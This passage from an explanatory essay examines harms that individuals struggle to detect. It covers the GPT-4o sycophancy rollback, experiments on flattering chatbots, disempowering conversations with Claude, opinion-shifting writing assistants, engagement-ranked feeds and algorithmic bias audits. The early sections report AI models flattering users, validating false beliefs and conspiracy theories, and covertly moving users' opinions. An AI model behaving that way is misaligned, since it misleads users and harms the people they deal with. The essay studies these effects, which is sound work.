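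Before the release, OpenAI A/B tested the update on a small number of users, comparing versions on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Results on its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Two days after the release it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

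In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results were good.

Users did notice this error. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, and even of support for delusions, before OpenAI withdrew the update. But regular users could compare it with the less flattering version they had been using a week earlier. They would have found the change harder to spot if OpenAI had spread it over twenty small updates, and new users would have had no earlier version to compare it with.

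Complaints are also a poor check on a system trained on ratings, because complaints and ratings both depend on the user's immediate reaction. Training on ratings makes users less likely to see the responses they would dislike and complain about. The remaining responses please users, whether or not they help.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Sycophancy was common well beyond that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o older than the withdrawn update. On requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than human advisers did (newspaper-style columnists and popular Reddit commenters). The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are at fault.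 The forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but on average the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases.

Two randomised experiments then measured how such responses affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four such disputes and read an AI response that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the effect of the flattering version.

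| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right, on a 7-point scale | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, on a 7-point scale | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

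Many participants apparently mistook flattery for an impartial opinion, since they described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

The live experiment probably overstates the effect of flattery compared with ordinary advice. Its critical chatbot treated every participant as in the wrong, so part of the one-point gap may come from criticism making people less confident. The experiments also measured what people intended immediately afterwards, and some who said they would not apologise may have apologised the next day. If the effect carries over into behaviour, the person harmed will often be a flatmate or relative who never gets an apology and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

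### Ratings of disempowering conversations

Later evidence comes from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they published the study. The researchers count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leaves a user with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really her own, or actions that conflict with her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. For example, a chatbot might agree that strangers are conspiring against the user, or write every message she sends to her partner. An AI model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a test over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings.

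Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

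The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three outcomes had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only where the transcript showed that users had judged or acted against their own values, and those transcripts often included expressions of regret. Ratings therefore fell mainly where users had already recognised the harm.

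Users choose which conversations to rate, and the researchers couldn't know how the same people would have rated a less compliant response. Differences in subject matter are less likely to explain the pattern, which held across all the subjects they examined.

The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people will prefer and supplies a reward signal during training. This one had been trained on honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, generated up to 32 responses to each, and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering responses changed little as they chose from more responses. On these prompts, an objective broader than user approval alone neither strongly rewarded disempowering responses nor made them less common.

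### Writing assistants that shift opinions

Flattery mostly confirms what users already think, but writing assistants can change their views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, set up to produce arguments that it is. Another group received suggestions for the opposite view, and a control group wrote unaided.

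People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains only part of this, because the difference was also significant among people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant shifted survey opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. People took the survey soon after writing, so the shift may have faded later.

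Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it said that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Only about 20% of those who disagreed thought that it had influenced their argument. The slant was heavy, with 86% of the full sentences it suggested supporting its assigned side. Users would presumably find a subtler slant harder to detect.

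*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people: participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift. Telling people about a system's influence may therefore protect them less than telling them that it made a decision.

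One explanation is that an AI assistant changes how people write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who write with AI stop drawing ideas from memory and instead evaluate and elaborate on the AI's ideas. A writer may then ask whether each suggestion is reasonable, and never consider what she would have written without it.

People defer to AI even on simple perceptual questions. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of trials where the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3% where it agreed.

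A writer would check whether an assistant has misrepresented her by comparing the finished post with her own opinion. She could notice a change to the text alone, but if the assistant has also moved her opinion towards the text, the two match and she finds nothing to object to.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent looking. They treat engagement as a revealed preference, one inferred from what people do rather than from what they say they want when asked (a stated preference).

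Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking algorithm with a chronological feed. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. The users saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The algorithm's selection contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and it left users feeling worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

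Randomised experiments at Twitter had shown that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their posts, so it was succeeding by the platform's own measure. When the researchers instead ranked the collected posts by what users said they preferred, there was less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that users already agreed with.

In a follow-up, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and labelled the posts in their feeds by the values they expressed, such as caring or tradition. They then correlated each user's ranking of these values with the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted ran slightly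 against them (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). Users underestimated the mismatch, with members of both parties thinking that the algorithm promoted values slightly in line with their own.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are part of the cause. People's likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies fitted less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People may reply to argue with posts that offend them, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. The researchers have not tested this mechanism causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. If they are right,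 users who reply angrily, which for many is the closest they come to complaining, are shown more of what they object to.

### Whether a satisfied person is harmed

The flatmate who never gets an apology is harmed whatever the user thinks of the chatbot. People disagree about whether the satisfied user is harmed too.

On one view, the user's own judgement settles whether a response harmed her, because she knows her aims better than a developer or regulator does. Milli and colleagues note that economists often give priority to what people choose over what they say they want, since the latter may not predict what they do. Someone who gives a reassuring response a thumbs-up may have wanted reassurance. If so, the high ratings of supposedly disempowering conversations are evidence that the researchers mislabelled them. Sharma and colleagues allow that their results may reflect a robust desire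 to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. A changed opinion doesn't prove harm either, because teachers and friends also change people's opinions.

On the opposing view, the judgement a person would make later or with better information should take priority. The main objection is that nobody can observe that judgement directly, so anyone could override her by claiming to know it. A developer who believes that users would be happier with less politics could remove it from their feeds and say that they would choose this if they were better informed.

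The objection is much weaker when the person's satisfaction rests on a factual mistake. Suppose a woman leaves her partner because a chatbot wrongly assured her that he was lying. She has made a mistake by her own standards, and showing this requires only facts about him, not an opinion on how she should live. No comparable fact settles whether social media is good for society, so it is hard to say that the people in Jakesch's experiment ended up with worse opinions. They have a stronger complaint that the assistant influenced them without their knowledge, even if they like the opinions they now hold.

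Some of the cases that Sharma and colleagues found also pose a problem for the view that satisfaction settles the matter. In one group of about 50 cases, users believed elaborate conspiracy theories that the chatbot had validated, and had acted on them. The consequences included financial losses, damaged relationships and legal trouble, but most of the users still believed the theories. If satisfaction settled the matter, a falsehood would do less harm the more convincing it was. A defender could answer that satisfaction counts only when it rests on true beliefs, but that concedes much of the opposing view.

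Both sides can accept regret as evidence, because it is the person's own judgement. In another group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that the chatbot drafted or coached, mostly to partners and relatives, and many regretted it immediately. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the recipient reacts badly, so researchers would need to compare the two rates of regret. If 12% of people regretted sending messages that a chatbot drafted and 10% regretted sending their own, the chatbot would account for at most a small part of the regret.

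They would also have to ask people some time later. Sharma and colleagues found that users had visibly acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, but they treat this figure as a lower bound because they could detect regret only when a user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Even a well-timed survey would miss people who still believed what the chatbot had told them, and people whose opinions had changed would judge the change by their new opinions.

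## Harm that shows only when many decisions are compared

A person who knows about a decision and dislikes the result still needs a benchmark to judge whether it was wrong. The roofer can use her ten years of settled debts, but no single file would show that a system refuses one group of people too often. Finding that fault requires comparing many decisions.

### What one refusal reveals

Suppose a sound lending model refuses 25% of applicants, women and men alike, while a faulty version refuses 25% of men but 30% of women. The bank refuses a woman's application. How much this should change her opinion of the model depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a refusal if the model is faulty divided by its probability if the model is sound. Here it is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2.

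She converts her earlier suspicion into odds and multiplies by the ratio. If she thought there was a 10% chance that the model was faulty, her odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 1.2 to 9, so the refusal should raise her suspicion from 10% to 1.2 / 10.2, or about 12%. An approval has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93, so it should lower her suspicion from 10% to 9.4%.

Even if a woman who was refused a loan knew that the lending model was biased against women, she could not tell whether the bias had caused her refusal. Suppose 10,000 women apply and the model refuses 3,000. If an unbiased model would have refused 2,500, and the bias only adds refusals, each refused woman has a one in six chance of being among the 500 refused because of the bias. A loan officer who reviewed the files one by one would struggle to identify those 500, because a slight bias mostly changes the result for applicants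 near the threshold, where a refusal is easy to defend.

Now suppose that she could apply again and again, that the decisions were independent, and that she somehow knew both refusal rates. The ratios from separate decisions multiply, so their logarithms add. If the model is faulty, 30% of her applications end in a refusal, which adds ln 1.2 = 0.1823 to the total. The other 70% end in an approval, which subtracts 0.0690. On average, each decision adds:

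0.30 × 0.1823 − 0.70 × 0.0690 = 0.0064

A likelihood ratio of 20 is a reasonable standard for strong evidence, and it would raise a 10% suspicion to 69%. Since ln 20 is about 3.00, she would need 3.00 / 0.0064, or about 470 decisions. By then she would typically have 141 refusals, compared with about 118 under a sound model. Even after 470 decisions, about half the women in her position would by chance still have a ratio below 20, and about one in eight would have a ratio below 1, which favours the sound model.

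An auditor who has the bank's records does not know either rate in advance and has to estimate both. The usual approach is to choose a sample large enough for a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power. Such a test reports a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists, and detects a real difference of the expected size in 80% of cases. For rates of 25% and 30%, the number of people needed in each group is:

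n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors the gap must exceed to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives the test 80% power. The table repeats both calculations for other sizes of fault, with the sound model's refusal rate held at 25%.

| Women the faulty model refuses | Likelihood ratio of one refusal | Suspicion after one refusal (10% before) | Decisions one woman would need | People an auditor needs in each group |
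|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.08 | 10.7% | 2,860 | 7,550 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 11.8% | 470 | 1,250 |
| 35% | 1.4 | 13.5% | 120 | 330 |
| 45% | 1.8 | 16.7% | 32 | 85 |

Even when a bank's model refuses women almost twice as often as it should, a woman's own refusal is only weak evidence that the model is faulty. An auditor can find the fault easily by comparing the decisions for 85 women and 85 men, which the bank probably makes in a morning.

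Refused women could pool their letters but, like the flagged Swedish parents, they would have only one side of the results and could not work out a refusal rate. The bank holds the figures for both sides. (A stream of complaints can still carry some information without them, as a later section explains.)

### A health score that predicted spending

The best-known example of a wrong proxy was found through a comparison of this kind. US hospitals and insurers often use commercial software to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans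 a year.

The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not her race, to predict how much her care would cost the next year, with cost standing in for health need. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider them if they scored above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues analyzed the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs at every level of the score, so the software predicted its target about equally well for both groups. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also pointed to worse health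 among Black patients, including more severe diabetes and high blood pressure.

This happened because the US health system spends about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer patients find it harder to take time off work or travel to a clinic, and the researchers also cite evidence that Black patients receive less care because of their race. The software predicted lower costs for Black patients and so ranked them as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it automatically identified. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold, the Black share rose to 46.5%.

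If a Black patient with five chronic conditions had complained that she deserved a place, the hospital could have checked the software's prediction against her later bills and found it accurate. The same check would have led the bank to file the roofer as an exception. She also had no useful comparison to make, because some White patients with five conditions fell below the threshold too, and an average gap of one condition is easily lost in the variation between individuals.

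The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different objectives. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% for one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. An objective that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

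In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, asking it to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2021, Obermeyer and co-authors published an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which tells organisations how to check whether a model's target matches what they want to know. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services gave hospitals and insurers that receive federal money until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools. These actions do not show how many hospitals have replaced the original score.

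### Pay data, one department at a time

People can miss a pattern even when they have all the data. *Cognitive Biases in the Perception of Discrimination* (Crosby, Clayton and colleagues, 1986) showed this, and Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes the design that several studies used. Students read about a made-up company that underpaid women in all ten departments. Half saw the sex, performance and salary figures in one large table, and the other half saw the same figures one department at a time. Students who saw the table were much more likely to notice the discrimination.

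A plausible reason is that a reader can explain away the difference between the man and the woman in any one department. Perhaps the woman in accounts has less experience, or the man in sales had a good year. Ten such explanations are much less convincing together, but a reader who sees one department at a time never has to defend all ten at once.

*Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* reports that, in later experiments with ten-department companies, people easily noticed when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department, but had more difficulty when that sex earned more by the wrong amount. For example, suppose a company generally pays $2,000 more for each point of performance, and the women in one department average two points more than the men. If the women earn $1,000 less than the men, most readers will see a problem. If the women earn $1,000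 more, the ranking looks fair, although they should earn $4,000 more. *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers* (Rutte and Messick, 1996) reports two further experiments in which both the amount of pay information and its format changed people's judgements of fairness.

People also judge bias by whichever half of the results they see. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, told 448 Americans about a school principal who hired half the applicants for teaching jobs. Women made up 20% of the applicants and were as qualified as the men. Some participants learned that 20% of the people hired were women, and the rest learned that 20% of the people rejected were women. Since the principal hired half the applicants, each fact implies the other, and both mean that the principal hired women and men at the same rate. On a scale where 5 meant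 no bias, higher numbers meant bias against women and lower numbers meant bias against men, the average rating was 5.64 among participants who saw the hires and 4.53 among those who saw the rejections.

Hsee and Li attribute this to two habits. People ignore the results they haven't seen, even though they could work them out, and they expect the results they have seen to be evenly split. In a separate sample, the median participant said the ideal proportion of women was 50%, in a pool where only 20% were women. Their theory predicts no effect when the pool is evenly split and a larger effect as it becomes more lopsided. The effect also appeared when the decisions really were biased. In a scenario about layoffs, a company kept few southerners and dismissed many. Participants who saw the list of people kept rated the bias against southerners at 8.07, compared with 6.57 among those who saw the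 list of people dismissed.

Hsee and Li define the correct method as comparing a group's share of those accepted with its share of those rejected. The public can often see whom a company has hired, but rarely whom it has turned down.

### Sensitivity and readiness to suspect

More recently, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues used signal detection theory in *On Bias in Detecting Bias* to separate two reasons why one person reports bias and another does not. The first is sensitivity, the ability to tell biased decisions from unbiased ones. It is zero for someone who guesses, and grows as the evidence from biased and unbiased decisions becomes easier to tell apart. The second is response bias, which is how readily a person says "biased" when the evidence is unclear. Someone who says it more readily catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Higher sensitivity allows her to reduce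 both missed cases and false alarms.

In the first study, 247 people learned a company's rule that an employee deserved a pay raise if their three scores averaged above 3.5. After correctly predicting 18 of 20 consecutive decisions, they judged 256 decisions, each shown with the employee's photograph, name and scores. Half the women and half the men deserved a raise, but the company had refused one to half of the deserving women and given one to half of the undeserving men. As a result, 25% of women and 75% of men received a raise.

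Participants were more likely to call a decision biased when the company had denied a raise than when it had granted one. Across the studies, the harm a decision caused had a large effect on response bias (how readily people judged a decision to be biased) and only a small effect on sensitivity (how well they told biased decisions from unbiased ones). Expectations about who usually suffers discrimination also affected response bias, and participants were more likely to suspect bias when a woman had lost out than when a man had. Complaints could therefore be a particularly poor guide to bias in AI systems, which may disadvantage people who do not match anyone's idea of a typical victim.

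Unlike real applicants, these participants knew the correct rule and had heard that people had complained of bias. In the lending example, a woman who concluded that the model was faulty whenever it refused her would be right 30% of the time if it was faulty and wrong 25% of the time if it was sound, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.15. Jakob and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who scored below 0.1 because they suspected that those participants had not engaged with the task.

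A campaign that encourages people to complain, like the one the Swedish Equality Ombudsman ran, mostly makes them readier to suspect bias, so it will produce more correct complaints and more mistaken ones. Publishing refusal rates for each group would instead help people tell biased decisions from fair ones.

### Believing in the pattern but not in one's own case

People often accept that their group faces discrimination while doubting that they have experienced it themselves. Psychologists call this the personal/group discrimination discrepancy (Porter, *The Personal/Group Discrimination Discrepancy*, 1991; Foster and Matheson, *Perceiving and responding to the Personal/group discrimination discrepancy*). Gilbert describes a survey, led by Crosby in the 1980s, of 182 men and 163 women with similar ages, education and types of job. The women earned significantly less on average. Most of them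 regarded sex discrimination as a serious social problem, but only 13 of them felt that both they and women in general were getting less than they should.

One cause is whom people compare themselves with. Women who compared their pay with that of other women in their field felt satisfied, while those who compared themselves with mostly male groups were more likely to feel discriminated against. The researchers also point to more emotional motives, such as the wish to believe that the world is fair. Similarly, *A Social Psychological Perspective on Perceiving and Reporting Discrimination* (2006) links people's perceptions of discrimination to their belief that society rewards merit.

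The researchers call this denial, but an individual's doubt can be reasonable. The woman whom the bank refused may know that the model is biased and still correctly believe that it would probably have refused her without the bias, since the odds are five to one. All 3,000 refused women could reason this way, although 500 of them would have been approved by an unbiased model. Doubt is harder to defend in the pay survey, because a company that underpays women in general probably underpays most of them by some amount.

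Someone can also notice why she lost out and accept the reason. Major, Quinton and McCoy (2002), in *Antecedents and Consequences of Attributions to Discrimination*, define an attribution to discrimination as combining two judgements, that the treatment was unjust and that it was based on group membership. They describe an experiment in which a man turned down overweight women as partners. The women thought their weight was the reason but did not blame his prejudice, perhaps because people tend to regard weight as something a person controls. A loan applicant might likewise learn that a model marked her down for irregular income and think this fair, without knowing that marking people down for this ruled out many who would have repaid.

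Major and colleagues describe two rival theories, one that people who often face prejudice are too quick to see it and another that they are too slow. They point out that these theories are difficult to test because researchers, like the people they study, have few objective standards for judging whether discrimination occurred in a given case.

### Laws that rely on suspicion

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European anti-discrimination law has depended on people sensing that something is wrong. To start a case, a claimant must show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a legally protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in a similar situation. Only then must the defendant justify the practice or refute the claim. The law largely leaves courts to decide which groups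 to compare and how large a gap matters.

Human discrimination leaves clues that can prompt a claim. An employee sees whom her manager promotes, and a shopper can read the prices that everyone else pays. If an airline hires only pilots above a certain height, anyone can see that the rule will exclude more women than men, and height statistics will prove it. Someone scored by an algorithm often gets no such clue, because she does not know the rule, whom it grouped her with, or how it treated other groups. The algorithm may also disadvantage a group that has no name and no legal protection. Wachter and colleagues conclude that intuition can no longer be the main way to find discrimination.

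Their argument probably overstates how well intuition worked before algorithms. The women in Crosby's survey worked for human managers and most did not think they were underpaid, and the students missed a pattern across all ten departments. Algorithms make this weakness worse by removing the remaining clues, but they also leave records that make such patterns easier to measure if someone with access looks.

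Wachter and colleagues propose a standard measure for this purpose, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted, as Hsee and Li recommend, but separately within categories of similar cases, and then averages the results. Suppose 300 women and 300 men apply to a company, which hires 100 of the women and 140 of the men. Women make up 56% of the rejected and 42% of the hired, but this apparent bias arises because more of the women applied for jobs with a low hiring rate. Office jobs had 200 female and 100 male applicants, and the company hired 20% of each sex. Warehouse jobs had the other 100 women and 200 men, and it hired 60% of each. Within each type of job, women's share of the rejected equals their share of the hired, so the conditional disparity is zero.

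The result depends on the choice of categories. If the company had steered women towards office jobs, comparing men and women within each job would hide the bias. Similarly, an auditor of the health software who compared Black and White patients with equal spending would have found little difference in their scores, because the software used spending as a faulty proxy for health. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing patients with similar health.

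### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday seems to contradict the claim that people cannot sense automated discrimination. Workday sells software that many employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, suspected that the software was screening him out. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it over several years and employers rejected him every time, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. He also described a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

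Unlike most people, Mobley had about a hundred results and could see that the same company's software handled all of them. But the strength of his evidence depends on how often employers would have rejected him if the software was sound, which he did not know. Suppose they would reject 95% of applications from someone with his qualifications if the software was sound, and 98% if it was faulty. Then 100 straight rejections would be (98/95)¹⁰⁰, or about 22, times as likely with faulty software, which would raise a 10% suspicion that the software was faulty to 71%. If the rejection rate with sound software was 97%, they would be only 2.8 times as likely, and the suspicion would rise only to 24%.

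The calculation also treats the rejections as independent. If one program screened much the same CV a hundred times, it may have repeated a single judgement, whether correct or biased. The hundred rejections would then be little better evidence than one.

The lawsuit has moved slowly. Mobley complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, in June 2021. The agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). Workday was not his prospective employer, so he had to show that the law covered the company. *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (Akin, 2026) explains that the court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an agent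 of the employers that used its software.

In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard as a low bar, which Mobley met by alleging that Workday used a single system to score and screen all of them. Workday objected that notices might have to go to "hundreds of millions" of users, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). A group that large would be hard to notify, but its size would also make even a tiny difference between age groups measurable. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

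The latest decision, in June 2026, was on Workday's motion to dismiss, and the law firm Duane Morris notes that it was not a final ruling on the merits. About eight years after the first of these applications, in 2018, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Mobley's suspicion was enough to start a case, which supports a modest role for individual complaints. But he can prove disparate impact only with data on how the software treated other applicants, which Workday and its customers hold.

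### The Apple Card inquiry

A person can also suspect bias where a proper comparison finds none. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap with his wife, and many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, which issued the card.

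The complaints were reasonable grounds for an inquiry but weak evidence of bias. Even under a fair model, many wives will have lower limits than their husbands, and with enough customers some of the gaps will be very large. Couples with large gaps are the ones who post about them, and their posts attract others with similar stories. Husbands with the lower limit may be less likely to see a pattern if, as Jakob and colleagues found, people suspect bias against women more readily than bias against men.

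The Department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Many of those who complained had assumed that spouses who share their finances should receive the same terms, but lenders assess each person's own credit history. A wife who uses her husband's card as an additional cardholder may have a much thinner record than he does. The Department did criticise the bank's customer service and the lack of transparency about its decisions, which had made the suspicion hard to dispel.

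If the bank had instead raised women's limits without checking the complaints, it might have lent some of them more than they could repay. The inquiry took about 16 months, but it could answer a question that no couple could settle by comparing two cards. Its answer depends on treating credit history as a fair basis for comparison, which lending law allows. If a wife has managed the household budget for 20 years but every account is in her husband's name, her credit history may badly underestimate how reliably she would repay. A comparison of women and men with equivalent credit histories would not detect that.

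## Harm measured against an outcome that never happened

The Apple Card inquiry compared women with men who had similar credit records. Often, though, harm depends on how a person's outcome compares with the one they would have had under a different decision. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so the person can't compare them.

### Potential outcomes

Suppose an employment service now uses an AI system, instead of caseworkers, to choose each jobseeker's training course. The system sends a laid-off warehouse supervisor on a bookkeeping course, and six months later she has no job. Statisticians describe her situation with two potential outcomes. Y(1) is her result if the system chooses, and Y(0) is her result if a caseworker does, with 1 for having a job after six months and 0 for not. The system's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if it kept her from having a job, 0 if it made no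 difference and +1 if it got her one.

She knows that Y(1) = 0, but she cannot tell from what she has seen whether a caseworker would have chosen a forklift course that led to a job or whether she would have been unemployed either way. For each person, we can observe only the outcome of the option actually chosen, which Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. Taking the forklift course next year would not answer the question, because by then she would have a longer gap in her CV and be looking for work in a different market.

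The roofer was better placed because the refusal was itself a loss, and she knew an approval would have given her the money. But she will never learn whether a van bought with the loan would have earned more than it cost.

### What counts as counterfactual harm

The most common definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. Under this account, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*). For the supervisor, harm is the larger of 0 and Y(0) − Y(1), so it is 1 if a caseworker's choice would have led to a job and 0 otherwise.

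Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that any definition of harm based only on actual results conflicts with basic intuitions in some cases. In one of their examples, a disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive. But half of the patients killed by the allergic reaction, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without treatment, whereas the first treatment harms nobody. When Richens and colleagues applied their own definition to drug doses, they found doses that were as effective as those chosen by the standard method and significantly less harmful.

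The definition also has awkward consequences. Suppose an employer screens applicants with two programs in turn, and each rejects anyone over 55. The first rejects a 58-year-old, so her application never reaches the second. The second would have rejected her anyway, so on the counterfactual comparative account the first did not harm her. The second never processed her application, so it did not harm her either, even though she was rejected because of her age.

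*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) avoids this result by defining harm through causes. The follow-up paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), sets out a test that changes one decision while allowing some facts to stay as they actually were. The second program never rejected the applicant. If that fact stays fixed and the first program passes her, she gets an interview. The first program therefore caused her to lose the interview, and harmed her.

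Another objection is that the account treats a failure to help as a harm. Every customer of a bank would be better off if it sent them €1,000, so on this account the bank seems to harm them all by keeping the money. Beckers and colleagues deal with this by adding a default level of wellbeing, and a person who does not fall below it has not been harmed. Richens and colleagues instead use a default action, and compare the outcome with what that action would have brought about.

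Someone has to choose the default, and that choice can decide whether a person counts as harmed. If the supervisor's default is the course a caseworker would have picked, the system may have harmed her. If the default is no course at all, the bookkeeping course may have done her no harm. She and the employment service could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether she was harmed. Beckers and colleagues' definition is also harder for her to apply than the simpler one, because she would need to know how each step in the process affected the next.

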